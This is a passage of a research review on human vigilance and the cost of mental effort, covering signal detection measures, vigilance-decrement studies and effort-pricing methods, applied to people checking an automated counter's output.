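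The SART has the same limitation. Participants see the digits 1 to 9 in random order, one every 1.15 seconds in the original version, and press a key for every digit except 3. Patients with brain injuries make more errors on it, as do people who report more absent-mindedness in daily life. However, Bedi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the errors are linked to a strong readiness to press, and that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the task to be a good measure of vigilance. The SART resembles one part of oversight quite closely, since a supervisor who clicks "accept" on one correct report after another also has to stop when a wrong one appears. But it leaves out the difficulty of finding the error, because a 3 is obvious and a wrong count of zeros is not.

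The CTET shows a continuous stream of images. Most stay on the screen for 800 milliseconds, and the participant responds to the one in ten that stays for 1,120. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, recommend the task because detections fall within about three minutes, which lets experimenters produce the decrement several times in one session. Because participants rarely respond, the task yields few reaction times and little information about changes from one moment to the next. Participants also make few false alarms, and Skinner and Giesbrecht note that earlier CTET studies had reported only detection rates.

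### Sensitivity and criterion

A detection rate can fall because the participant has become worse at telling targets from non-targets, or because the participant now wants more evidence before responding. Signal detection theory separates these with two scores:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of targets correctly reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets reported as targets. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05.

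Signal detection theory assumes that every event gives the participant some amount of evidence that it is a target. This amount varies randomly, following one bell curve for targets and another for non-targets. Targets give more evidence on average, but the curves overlap, so some non-targets give more evidence than some targets. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The participant reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, and the criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to that cutoff. A c of zero means the participant favours neither response, and a higher c means more reluctance to report a target.

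Suppose a participant detects 85 percent of targets in the first block of a watch and gives false alarms on 5 percent of non-targets. In the last block, the rates are 70 and 2 percent.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 85% | 5% | 1.04 + 1.64 = 2.68 | −½ (1.04 − 1.64) = 0.30 |
| Last block | 70% | 2% | 0.52 + 2.05 = 2.58 | −½ (0.52 − 2.05) = 0.76 |

The participant's hit rate fell by 15 percentage points, almost entirely because they became more reluctant to respond. Sensitivity (d′) barely changed, and that change alone would have left the hit rate at about 84 percent in the last block. The change in criterion alone would have lowered it to about 72 percent.

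This reluctance may even be sensible. Suppose the same rates describe a supervisor who reviews 1,000 reports from the automated counter in each block, 100 of them wrong. In the first block, the supervisor misses 15 wrong reports and rejects 45 correct ones, making 60 mistakes. In the last block, the supervisor misses 30 and rejects 18, making 48 mistakes. The detection rate alone would show only a decline, even though the supervisor makes fewer mistakes overall. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

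### When there are almost no false alarms

The two formulas work badly at the low false-alarm rates that many detection tasks produce. Suppose a participant detects 16 of 20 targets in a block that also contains 200 non-targets. d′ is 3.17 with two false alarms and 3.42 with one. With none, z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ is infinite. A single accidental key press can therefore change the score more than a real loss of sensitivity would.

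The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, in which researchers add 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of targets and non-targets. The participant with no false alarms then has a hit rate of 16.5/21, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/201 and a d′ of 3.60. The correction makes the score finite, but a single false alarm still lowers it by more than a third of a point, to 3.23.

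It also can't recover information that the participant never supplied. Suppose someone's true d′ stays at 4.5 throughout a watch while their criterion rises from 0.5 to 1. Their hit rate falls from 96 to 89 percent, and their expected false-alarm rate falls from 0.3 to 0.06 percent. With 100 non-targets per block, they will probably make no false alarms in either block. The experimenter therefore sees only the drop in hits and calculates that d′ has fallen by about half a point, although only the criterion has changed.

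Some researchers use a different sensitivity score, A′, partly because they think it makes no assumptions about bell curves. *The vigilance decrement* describes simulations in which McCarley and colleagues kept true sensitivity constant and moved only the criterion. A′ still fell as the criterion moved away from zero in either direction. Sensitivity scores with the log-linear correction were less affected.

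Experimenters can instead design tasks that produce more false alarms. In 1970, Swets and Kristofferson advised researchers to use weak targets (d′ between 1 and 2) and to aim for false-alarm rates above 2 percent. They also recommended measuring performance at several criterion levels, which experimenters can do by asking for a confidence rating after each event. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest making CTET participants more willing to respond by changing the target rate, the instructions or the rewards. But Harry Jerison, a vigilance researcher, argued in 1977 that people in these tasks naturally make few false alarms, and that inducing more may remove the features that make the task a test of sustained attention. I think both positions are reasonable, because frequent false alarms make it easier to find out what declines, but a task with few is more like watching a reliable machine.

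### What declines during a watch

Since researchers first applied signal detection theory to vigilance, they have disagreed about whether participants' criterion rises during a watch or their sensitivity falls. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that the criterion rises, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor concluded that sensitivity falls. By 1977, after some 30 further applications of the theory, Swets judged that the criterion consistently became stricter, while sensitivity (d′) fell only in exceptional cases, by about 20 percent where the fall was statistically significant. However, a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which combined 138 conditions from 42 studies, found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, by 0.73 on average on a standardised scale.

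In 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these losses in sensitivity were artefacts of very low false-alarm rates. They had online participants watch a stream of words and respond to four-legged animals. In one version, the other words named ordinary objects. In another, some were lures, which named animals without four legs, such as "canary" or "lobster", and led to more false alarms. Sensitivity appeared to fall when the researchers scored all responses together. When they compared only targets with lures, the criterion still rose but sensitivity did not fall.

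Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, disputed this reading. Participants who see lures have to distinguish targets from lures, targets from objects, and lures from objects. Each comparison has its own sensitivity, so any one of them is hard to interpret alone. This is a fair criticism of the lure task, but rare false alarms remain a problem. *The vigilance decrement* reports that in a large later study by Luna and colleagues, sensitivity appeared to fall only among participants who made almost no false alarms at the start.

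Participants may also stop attending for a while. Here a lapse means a period in which the participant's response doesn't depend on the event, whereas PVT researchers use the word for a slow response. Lapses distort both d′ and c. Suppose the participant with 85 percent hits and 5 percent false alarms doesn't attend or respond to one event in ten. The hit rate becomes 76.5 percent and the false-alarm rate 4.5 percent, so d′ falls from 2.68 to 2.42 and c rises from 0.30 to 0.49. An experimenter who used only the two formulas would report lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither changed while the participant was attending.

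To separate these possibilities, McCarley and Yamani (2021, *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*) varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often participants responded at each strength. The result is usually an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, because participants need a stronger signal before they respond. Lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because an inattentive participant misses even an obvious target, and guesses raise its bottom. McCarley and Yamani compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last block.

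Later analyses found better support for changes in criterion and lapses than for a loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted psychometric curves to existing data from 553 people who had mostly reported the direction of an arrow, but sometimes had to notice that the arrow was slightly out of place or stop a timer. In the fitted curves, the apparent loss of sensitivity was replaced by evidence of more lapses. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, ran an online version of the psychometric-curve experiment and found decisive evidence of more lapses, strong evidence of a stricter criterion and only weak evidence of lower sensitivity. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint on a task in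 which participants judged the distance between two small marks, attributes the decrement to changes in bias, lapses and guesses, but not in sensitivity.

The method would suit oversight experiments. An experimenter could vary the size of the automated counter's mistakes, so that some totals are wrong by one and others by 60. A supervisor who accepts a total of 73 when the true figure is 74 may have miscounted, but one who accepts 135 for a grid that is half zeros almost certainly wasn't looking at the grid.

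Experimenters can also ask for a response to every event, so that not responding no longer counts as a decision. Two experiments with the CTET's judgement of duration show how much this may matter. In the earlier one, reported in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025), 56 participants watched images that lasted 800 or 1,200 milliseconds and were asked to respond only to the longer ones. Over time, sensitivity (d′) fell with a slope of 0.093 and the criterion (c) rose with a slope of 0.052. Because z(hit rate) equals d′/2 − c, these slopes imply that the two changes contributed about equally to the fall in hits. They also imply that the false-alarm rate hardly changed. Sensitivity and criterion may both have changed, but the same pattern would be expected if false alarms were already too rare to fall much further.

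In the later experiment in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026), participants had to label every image short or long. Short images lasted 1,640 milliseconds, and long ones, 10 percent of the total, lasted 2,040. Over time, hits and false alarms both fell, the criterion (c) rose with a slope of 0.068, and the change in sensitivity (d′) was small and not statistically significant. Participants also failed to respond to more images, but the researchers found that these omissions were not the main reason for the criterion shift.

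This is good evidence that a criterion shift alone can produce most of a decrement. It doesn't show that the apparent loss of sensitivity in the 2025 experiment was an artefact, because the images in the 2026 experiment also came about half as fast, and speed may affect sensitivity. Both results come from conference posters, so a full account of the methods may change how much weight they deserve.

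### Monitoring numbers

Most of this evidence comes from judgements about what people see, such as the size or duration of something on a screen. People who check AI output more often judge what numbers or words mean. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, studied a task closer to this kind of checking. Online participants imagined monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, and participants pressed the space bar if the set seemed to indicate malicious activity. Numbers from normal activity averaged 490 and numbers from attacks averaged 510, both with a standard deviation of 20. Someone who looked at only one number could reach a d′ of at most 1, and someone who averaged all four could reach 2. Attacks made up 20 percent of trials, and the task lasted 12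 minutes.

The researchers modelled the probability of a key press as

p(yes) = (1 − ϕ) × Φ((R − κ) / τ) + ϕ × π

Here R is the average of the four numbers and κ is the participant's cutoff. The random error in the participant's estimate of the average has a standard deviation of τ, so a larger τ means lower sensitivity. The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The lapse rate, ϕ, is the probability that the participant isn't attending, and π is the probability of a key press during a lapse.

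Gyles and colleagues analysed 180 participants and compared the first four minutes with the last four. The estimated lapse rate rose from about 5 to 7 percent, and the probability of pressing during a lapse fell from 70 to 56 percent. The cutoff did not change. The error τ fell from 8.7 to 8.0, so participants became slightly better at judging the four numbers, perhaps through practice or because they had begun to use more of them. These changes partly cancelled out. Hits and false alarms each fell by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change, even though participants rated the mental effort at 80 out of 100.

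The instructions may have kept the cutoff stable. Participants knew that normal activity averaged below 500 and attacks above it, and a number is easier to remember than a shade of brightness. If so, giving supervisors an explicit rule for when to reject an output might keep their criterion from drifting.

Two details make the small effect less reassuring. The researchers excluded 20 people whose d′ fell below 0.25 in any of the three blocks. This removes people who misunderstood the task, but it would also remove someone who did well for eight minutes and then gave up. The estimated 70 percent chance of pressing during a lapse is also surprising, because someone whose mind has wandered would be more likely to do nothing. Some of these "lapses" may therefore be careless key presses. The researchers report that the pattern in the other estimates changed little when they assumed that inattentive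 participants never pressed.

### Memory load, event rate and target frequency

Some detection tasks require participants to compare each event with something they remember, and others show them everything they need. For example, a supervisor checking a figure against a table has to remember the table if it was on an earlier page, but not if it is on the same screen.

Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity (d′) falls only when a task combines a memory comparison with a high event rate. He tested this with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Some participants listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which required no comparison with earlier sounds. Others had to remember a standard tone and listen for a slightly louder one. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but d′ fell only when participants had to remember the standard and the sounds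 came 30 times a minute.

See and colleagues later found that sensitivity also declined in many other kinds of task, and that the effect of event rate was more complicated. Losses were much larger at faster event rates when participants compared physical properties, such as loudness, with a remembered standard. With letters or digits, losses at faster rates were larger when all the information was on the screen, but slightly smaller when participants had to remember a standard. Many of the studies they combined may have had too few false alarms to estimate d′ reliably, so I wouldn't use these patterns to predict results on a particular oversight task.

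In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) suspected that tasks with a memory load look worse partly because they take longer. They had 57 students play air traffic controllers for 40 minutes. Two letters appeared every two seconds, each a p or a d in red or blue. One group responded when the letters differed in shape or colour, a difference they could see on the screen. The other responded to a red p with a blue d, a combination they had to remember. The researchers first adjusted how long the letters stayed visible for each person, so that both groups began at a similar level of performance.

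Detections fell equally in both groups over the four ten-minute blocks. When the researchers counted responses slower than 1.5 seconds as misses, as many vigilance researchers do, the memory group did worse overall, but its decline was still no steeper. A time limit can therefore make slow, correct work look like poor detection. The researchers also tracked eye movements and found that participants looked at both letters less often as the session went on. Some errors may therefore have come from not looking, which neither d′ nor c measures.

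People respond more readily when targets are more frequent. In a 1969 experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed participants a row of six discs every two seconds, and a row was a target if one disc was slightly larger. They varied the target rate from 2 to 36 percent, and participants made more hits and more false alarms at higher rates. During the watch, the criterion rose, especially when targets were rare, while d′ stayed the same. Small differences in target rate may matter less. In the 2025 CTET experiment, Skinner and colleagues compared rates of 10, 15 and 20 percent and found a decrement at all three.

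Comparisons between experiments also suggest that hits decline more when targets are rarer. Gyles and colleagues found a one-point change when 20 percent of trials had targets, which they contrast with two earlier tasks that used pairs of digits. In one, at most 2 percent of trials had targets, and hits fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. In the other, at most 10 percent of trials had targets, and hits in several versions fell by 10 points or more between 20-minute blocks. The tasks differed in other ways, so target rate is only one possible explanation.

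Expectations help explain why the criterion rises. Craig analysed 30 published studies in 1978 and argued that participants begin by overestimating how often targets occur, then respond less often as they learn the true rate. Practice with more frequent targets can encourage the overestimate. Gartenberg and colleagues used targets on 25 percent of practice trials and about 3 percent of trials in the main session, while Gyles and colleagues used 50 percent in practice and 20 percent in the main session. Frequent targets make practice more efficient, but part of any later fall in responding may then come from participants adjusting to the lower rate. Experimenters measuring the effect of time on task should therefore give participants enough practice at the main session's target rate.

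### Vigilance tasks online

Online experiments make it easier to recruit enough people, but the experimenter can't control the screen, the lighting or a television in the background. In *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?*, Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues repeated Thomson, Besner and Smilek's online word task in a laboratory. They assigned 130 students to a version with lures or one without. Each of five periods contained 100 words, one every 1.3 seconds, and ten of the words named four-legged animals. The students gave up their watches, switched off their phones and worked in a quiet room without the experimenter present.

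The main results matched in both settings. Detections and false alarms declined over time, responses slowed, and the criterion became stricter. In the laboratory, though, detections fell less steadily and partly recovered after the third period. Sensitivity was harder to compare. Online, A′ fell when Thomson and colleagues counted all responses. In the laboratory, A′ and d′ both rose, and A′ also rose when Claypoole and colleagues compared only targets with lures. Two researchers running nearly the same experiment could therefore reach opposite conclusions if each reported a single sensitivity score.

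The vigilance decrement also seems to occur online, at least in short tasks with words or simple images. In the online psychometric-curve experiment by Gyles and colleagues, lapses increased and the criterion became stricter within a short watch. None of these experiments shows that a two-hour watch would work at home, where a bored participant can leave. Gyles and colleagues limited their number task to 12 minutes for that reason.

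## Putting a price on monitoring effort

A detection score measures how well someone watched, but not how much they disliked watching. Two supervisors might each catch 85 percent of the automated counter's wrong totals in an hour, yet one would do a second hour for £5 and the other would refuse £15. The one who would refuse is probably more likely to stop recounting once nobody is testing them.

The price people put on their effort can also help to explain why they score poorly. *Sleep deprivation increases the costs of attention* (Massar et al., 2019) suggests that people who are short of sleep may perform worse partly because they choose to put in less effort.

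The simplest way to put a price on effort is to ask participants what fair pay for it would be. In one early experiment, participants suggested fair pay for tasks in which they had to switch between rules, and their answers averaged $1.89 when switches were frequent and $0.89 when they were less frequent. But *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) points out that naming a fair price doesn't show that someone would actually accept that amount for their effort. Researchers therefore prefer to have participants make choices that determine how much they work and earn.

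### Effort discounting

Effort discounting measures how much pay a person gives up to do an easier or shorter task. Westbrook and colleagues used a memory task called the N-back, in which letters appear one at a time and participants report whether each matches the letter N places earlier. In the 1-back, they only compare each letter with the previous one, while in the 4-back they have to keep the last four letters in mind and update them with each new letter.

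The participants were 25 adults aged 18 to 30 and 25 aged 63 to 88. They first practised each level three times, up to the 6-back for the younger group and the 4-back for the older one. The researchers labelled the levels by colour so that numbers wouldn't influence what participants thought each level was worth.

Participants then chose between repeating a harder level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. The first offer for the 1-back was $1. If a participant chose the harder level, the computer raised the offer for the 1-back, and if they chose the 1-back, the computer lowered it. The first change was 50 cents, and each later change was half the previous one. Someone choosing between the 1-back and the 4-back might respond like this:

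| Choice | Offer for the 1-back | Offer for the 4-back | Participant chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 2 | $1.50 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 3 | $1.25 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 4 | $1.38 | $2.00 | 4-back |
| 5 | $1.44 | $2.00 | 1-back |
| 6 | $1.41 | $2.00 | 4-back |

After the sixth choice, the computer makes a last change of about 1.5 cents, to $1.42. This is the indifference point, the amount at which the participant likes both options equally. The subjective value of the harder offer is the indifference point divided by the fixed reward, here 1.42 / 2 = 0.71. The participant would give up 58 cents to do the 1-back instead. A subjective value of 1 would mean the harder level had no extra cost, and lower values mean higher costs.

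After participants had made all their choices, the computer drew one at random. Participants then did the level they had picked in that choice four more times and received the agreed amount each time. The researchers told them that payment depended on maintaining their effort, not on their accuracy. Otherwise, some might have avoided the 4-back because they expected to fail and lose the money.

Subjective value fell steadily as the task became harder. On average, the younger adults valued $2 for the 4-back at $0.98, and the older adults valued it at $0.40. They gave up $1.02 and $1.60, respectively, to avoid one run of 64 letters. Harder levels also produced more errors, but their values were still lower after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and speed. In both groups, some people almost always chose the harder level and others almost always chose the easier one.

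The two groups also show that matching people on performance doesn't ensure that they find the work equally costly. Older adults doing the 3-back had about the same sensitivity (d′) as younger adults doing the 4-back (1.74 and 1.65), but the older adults valued the offer for their level less.

A price compares effort with money, so a participant who cares little about $2 may look like one who finds the task very unpleasant. In Westbrook and colleagues' second experiment, older adults reported that the size of the offers had less influence on their choices than younger adults reported. Neither this difference nor income explained the age difference in discounting, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out that the groups valued money differently.

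The second experiment also varied the fixed reward. On average, participants valued $1 for the 3-back at $0.60 and $5 for the same work at $3.07. The amount they gave up to avoid the work therefore rose almost in proportion to the reward, from $0.40 to $1.93, and the share fell only slightly, from 40% to 39%. *A Pilot Study of Behavioral, Physiological, and Subjective Responses*, which compared boys with and without ADHD, also found that €5 lost a smaller share of its value than €2 as the N-back became harder.

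That is a problem for the model by Holstein and colleagues, which treats the cost of effort, λ, as fixed. If λ rises with the stakes, higher stakes will increase checking by less than the model predicts. λ may not rise this way in oversight, because the N-back participants chose between flat payments instead of earning bonuses for accuracy. Experimenters would still benefit from measuring λ with rewards similar to those in the task they want to understand.

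The procedure also never offers less money for the harder task. Some people may find the 1-back so dull that they would do the 2-back for less, but they would appear to have no preference between the two at equal pay. This limitation is serious for monitoring research, where the easiest option may also be the most boring. Westbrook and colleagues suggest starting with equal offers and letting the participant's first choice determine which one to adjust.

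### The price of a longer watch

People may find each moment of a vigilance task easy but dislike how long the task lasts. *The cortical oscillatory patterns associated with varying levels of reward* (Byrne, Kokmotou and colleagues, 2020) therefore measured the price of additional minutes. Participants did a version of the psychomotor vigilance task, clicking a mouse whenever a cross disappeared from the screen. In the first of two experiments, 29 people did this for 35 minutes, including practice, while the researchers recorded their brain activity.

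Participants then chose between £12 for another 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 minutes of the task and a smaller sum for one minute. The offer for one minute started at £6 and changed by £2.50 after the first choice, with each later change half the size of the previous one. Participants made six choices for each of the six lengths, or 36 in total, and the computer selected one to carry out.

Suppose a participant is indifferent between £12 for 30 minutes of monitoring and £7 for one minute. The subjective value of the longer task is 7/12 ≈ 0.58. The participant gives up £5 to avoid 29 more minutes of monitoring, which is about 17p a minute, or a little over £10 an hour.

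The subjective value of £12 fell as the watch became longer, but in the first experiment length explained only 17 percent of the variation. Much of the rest probably came from differences between people. The fitted curve gives a value of 6 at zero minutes, although £12 for no extra work should be worth £12. The article also prints the same equation for the second experiment, which had a different group of 17 participants, so at least one of the equations may be a mistake. The general decline is therefore better evidence than any particular value on the curve.

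The size of the changes also limits the prices this method can measure. The offer for one minute can't rise above about £10.84 within six choices, so a participant who doesn't mind watching at all, and would choose £12 for 30 minutes over £11.50 for one, would appear to dislike it slightly. If the first change had been £3, the offer could have reached £11.81.

A price for time on a task may also include the value of free time. If participants could leave after the one-minute task, the £5 would partly reflect the value of leaving early. Byrne and colleagues prevented this by telling participants that they had to stay in the laboratory for the full 30 minutes whatever they chose, so choosing one minute meant waiting for the rest of the time.

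Making participants wait in the laboratory removes the benefit of leaving early, but the price then depends on how they feel about waiting. If waiting is almost as dull as watching, they will give up little money to avoid watching, even if they dislike it a lot. If they can use their phones while they wait, the price also includes the enjoyment they would lose by watching. The researchers did not examine how boring it was to stay in the laboratory.

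Suppose the same participant would give up £8 to skip the 29 minutes of watching and go home. The cost of watching instead of waiting would still be £5, and the cost of having to stay would be £3. An experimenter could check the £3 by also offering people money to wait. Someone redesigning a screener's task needs the £5 figure, because the screener will be at work either way, but someone hiring people for an extra half hour needs the £8.

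Another solution is to keep the time constant and vary the work. *The role of cognitive effort in subjective reward devaluation and risky decision-making* (Apps, Grima and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while watching for a 7 in a rapid stream to one side. When a 3 appeared in the central stream, they had to shift their attention to the other side. Every trial lasted 14 seconds and required between one and six shifts. Participants then chose between one shift for one credit and two to six shifts for more credits.

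Participants were less willing to accept the harder offer when it involved more shifts. Their choices also depended somewhat on how many errors and button presses they had made in practice, but the number of shifts was a better predictor. Shifting attention between streams is closer to monitoring several screens than the N-back is, but 14 seconds is too short to capture what people dislike about a long watch.

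Participants also preferred to know how much effort a trial would take. When the pay was equal, most chose three shifts for certain over an even chance of one or five. A supervisor may therefore find a mix of very easy and very hard outputs more burdensome than outputs of constant difficulty, even if the total work is the same.

### Reservation wages

A reservation wage is the lowest pay for which someone will accept a task. Experimenters can find it with a price list, a table in which each row offers a different amount for the same extra work. The participant accepts or rejects each row, and the computer then picks one row to carry out.

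Suppose a supervisor rejects 30 extra recounts for £1.60 and accepts them for £1.80, the next amount on the list. Their measured reservation wage is £1.80, or 6p a recount, though the true figure lies between 5.3p and 6p. Smaller steps would narrow the range. Exaggerating doesn't help, because the supervisor's answers don't affect the amounts on the list. If they reject £2 and the computer picks that row, they lose work they would have been happy to do.

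This price covers people's time as well as their effort, unless those who decline the task have to stay anyway. At the Bonn students' pace of 50 seconds a grid, 30 recounts take 25 minutes, so £1.80 works out to £4.32 an hour.

Given a value for λ, the rule that Holstein and colleagues derived predicts when a supervisor will recount. Suppose a correct total earns 10p, a wrong one costs 10p, and the supervisor's recounts are right 95 percent of the time. If the effort of each recount is equivalent to losing 6p, the supervisor does better by accepting the program's answer whenever it has at least a 0.95 − 6/20 = 65 percent chance of being right. If the program is right 90 percent of the time, the reward and the penalty would each have to exceed 60p to make recounting worthwhile. Even that may not be enough if the cost of effort rises with the stakes.

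The wording of a price list can change the measured price considerably. Fallucchi and Kaufmann offered online workers between $0.25 and $4.00 extra to decode 15 more sequences of letters. One group chose between decoding 15 and 30 sequences in total. Another had to decode 15 and chose whether to do 15 more. Total work and pay were the same for both groups, but in one scenario the average reservation wage was $2.88 in the first group and $2.07 in the second, or about 19 and 14 cents per extra sequence. The second group seems to have largely ignored the work it already had to do. An experimenter who asks about 30 extra recounts should therefore remind participants how many recounts they will have done before starting the extra ones.

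Framing also affects discounting. In *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making*, participants were more willing to continue a vigilance task when offers were framed as avoiding a loss rather than gaining money, but gains and losses improved performance during the task about equally.

### A cost curve

The £0.06 figure is an average over 30 recounts, and the last recount may cost more than the first. Economists often describe the total cost of completing e items with the curve

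c(e) = k(e + ω)^α.

Here ω is other work that adds to the burden, such as a compulsory set of items, and k converts effort into money. Every item costs the same if the exponent α is 1, but each additional item costs more than the one before if α is greater than 1.

A participant who earns a piece rate of w per item and can stop at any time should stop when the next item would cost as much as it pays. This gives

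w = αk(e + ω)^(α − 1).

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln w = ln(αk) + (α − 1) ln(e + ω).

The experimenter observes how many items people complete at several piece rates, plots ln w against ln(e + ω), and fits a line. Its slope is α − 1, and its intercept gives k.

If a participant completes 40 items when paid £0.05 each and 60 when paid £0.10 each, and ω is 0, the slope is ln(0.10/0.05) / ln(60/40) = 0.693/0.405 ≈ 1.71, so α ≈ 2.7. The total cost on this curve is £0.74 for 40 items and £2.21 for 60. The first 40 items cost less than 2p each on average and the next 20 cost more than 7p each, a difference that a single price per item would hide.

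The curve can always be made to fit the results from two piece rates exactly, so the experimenter needs at least a third rate to test it. In this example, doubling the rate raises output by half, so the participant should complete 90 items at £0.20. If they stop at 65 instead, the curve is wrong or something else is limiting them, such as the end of the session.

The estimate of α also depends on ω. If the participant had to do ten compulsory items first and the experimenter sets ω to 10, the estimate rises from 2.7 to about 3.1 without any change in behaviour.

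*Temptation*, which studied online workers who counted zeros on two different days, used the same kind of curve, with ω = 10 for the ten compulsory rows each day. It estimated α at about 1.28, so doubling the total work raises the cost of one more row by about 21 percent. The estimate came from exchange rates between the days, not from piece rates. For example, workers could trade 360 rows on the first day for 240 a week later. People whose effort becomes more costly as they work should prefer to spread it over both days unless the exchange rate strongly favours one. These choices identify the shape of the curve but not k, so they can't be used to price a row in money.

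Estimating the curve from piece rates assumes that participants respond only to pay and the cost of effort. Someone who has decided to stop after earning £3 will do fewer items at a higher rate, which the curve can't describe if α is greater than 1. The order of the rates should also vary between participants.

### Which part of the task is costly?

A task may take more effort because people have to remember more, replace information more often or ignore distractions. In *Wagers for work*, Master, Curtis and Dayan (2024) tried to price each of these demands separately. They analysed data from 100 online workers who completed 32 rounds of 15 letters, each lasting about 24 seconds. In the easiest task, workers pressed a key whenever they saw a T. The other tasks were the 1-back, the 2-back and the "3-detect", in which workers looked for any letter that appeared three times in a row.

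Before each round, workers learned which of the three harder tasks was available and requested a wage of 1 to 5 points. The computer then drew an offer from the same range. If the offer was higher than the request, they did the task for the amount offered. If it was lower, they did the easiest task for 1 point. This auction encourages honest answers in the same way as a price list. A worker who would do the task for 2.5 points but asks for 4 will miss an offer they would have accepted if the computer draws 3.5.

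Workers requested an average of 2.8 points for the 2-back and 2.4 points each for the 1-back and the 3-detect. According to the researchers, the 1-back requires workers to remember one letter and the 3-detect requires two. The equal wages suggested that remembering a second letter takes little extra effort.

To estimate the costs more precisely, Master and colleagues worked out what a perfect performer would have to do in each round. They counted how often the contents of memory would change (updating), how many letters memory would have to hold (maintenance), and how often a letter would match the wrong item in memory (interference). In the 2-back, for example, people may wrongly respond to a letter that matches the previous one. The researchers then modelled how workers learned each task's cost and adjusted their requests.

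The estimated costs were 0.62 for updating, 0.60 for interference and 0.20 for maintenance. Updating happened much more often than interference, so it had a larger effect on what workers gave up, at 0.87 cents a round compared with 0.38 for interference and 0.26 for maintenance. A model with updating as the only cost fitted most workers' requests, and a model with more than one mental cost fitted best for only ten workers. Errors and button presses explained very little. Costs showed almost no sign of rising over the session, but sessions lasted only 37 minutes on average and workers rested for 30 seconds between rounds.

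If updating memory is also what makes checking burdensome, supervisors may mind a long table less than repeatedly replacing one remembered figure with another. An experimenter could test this by having people compare AI figures with a source shown either on the same screen or on a separate page, and asking what wage they would require for each version.

There are reasons to be cautious about the low price of maintenance, though. In the 3-detect, a worker could remember one letter instead of two and count its repetitions. The researchers didn't test a model with this strategy. If many workers used it, the equal wages for the 3-detect and the 1-back would be weak evidence about the cost of remembering a second letter. Also, interference occurred only in the 2-back, which was the hardest task in other ways too.

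The 100 workers were also an unusual group. Of the 270 who agreed to take part, 52 didn't reach the required accuracy in the 2-back and another 76 failed a quiz about the auction. The remaining losses came during the main experiment, where the program removed workers who had low accuracy or missed too many wage requests. People who find such tasks especially taxing are probably more likely to drop out, so the estimates may be too low for supervisors in general.

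The study doesn't price simple watching either. Looking for a T was the default task, so workers never requested a wage for it. To price that kind of monitoring, an experimenter would have to offer rest as the alternative.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they assume and how much of a participant's time they need:

| Method | Main assumption | Time or choices needed | Likely source of bias |
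|---|---|---|---|
| Effort discounting | People weigh pay against effort consistently | 30 to 36 choices, plus practice | How pleasant the easier option is |
| Price list | People can predict how they will feel about the extra work | 16 rows per list | Wording and the range of prices |
| Cost curve from piece rates | People stop when the next item isn't worth the pay | About 83 minutes for 100 grids at the Bonn pace | Earnings targets, time limits and fatigue |
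| Wage auction with a model | People understand the auction and use the strategy in the model | 37 minutes on average | Drop-out and the choice of model |

Another weakness of discounting, price lists and many other choice experiments is that each choice has only a small chance of taking effect. *Temptation* suggests that this can change behaviour. Its workers chose twice how to divide their counting work, once in advance and again on the first workday. When each decision had a 10 percent chance of taking effect, whether the work was imminent made no clear difference to their choices. When they knew on the workday that their choice would take effect, they postponed more of the work, as if future effort mattered only 58 percent as much as present effort.

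A supervisor who clicks "accept" avoids a recount immediately and with certainty. A price measured when only one of 36 choices is randomly selected to take effect may therefore understate how tempting that click is. The wage auction comes closer to the supervisor's situation because every request affects the next round.

For the automated counter, a price list is probably the best place to start. It is quick, and once participants have had some practice, the experimenter can offer them the exact work of interest, such as 30 recounts with the program's total on the screen. To measure how the cost grows over a long session, the experimenter could give a second list after an hour of recounting, which would take much less time than having everyone work at several piece rates.

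## Testing whether a task measures effort

The price that a price list gives for recounting may reflect something other than effort, such as counting speed. Suppose two supervisors would both count zeros for £4.32 an hour. One takes 40 seconds per grid and the other takes 80, so for 30 recounts they ask for £1.44 and £2.88 respectively. An experimenter looking only at these prices might conclude that the slower counter dislikes the effort twice as much, although both want the same pay per minute.

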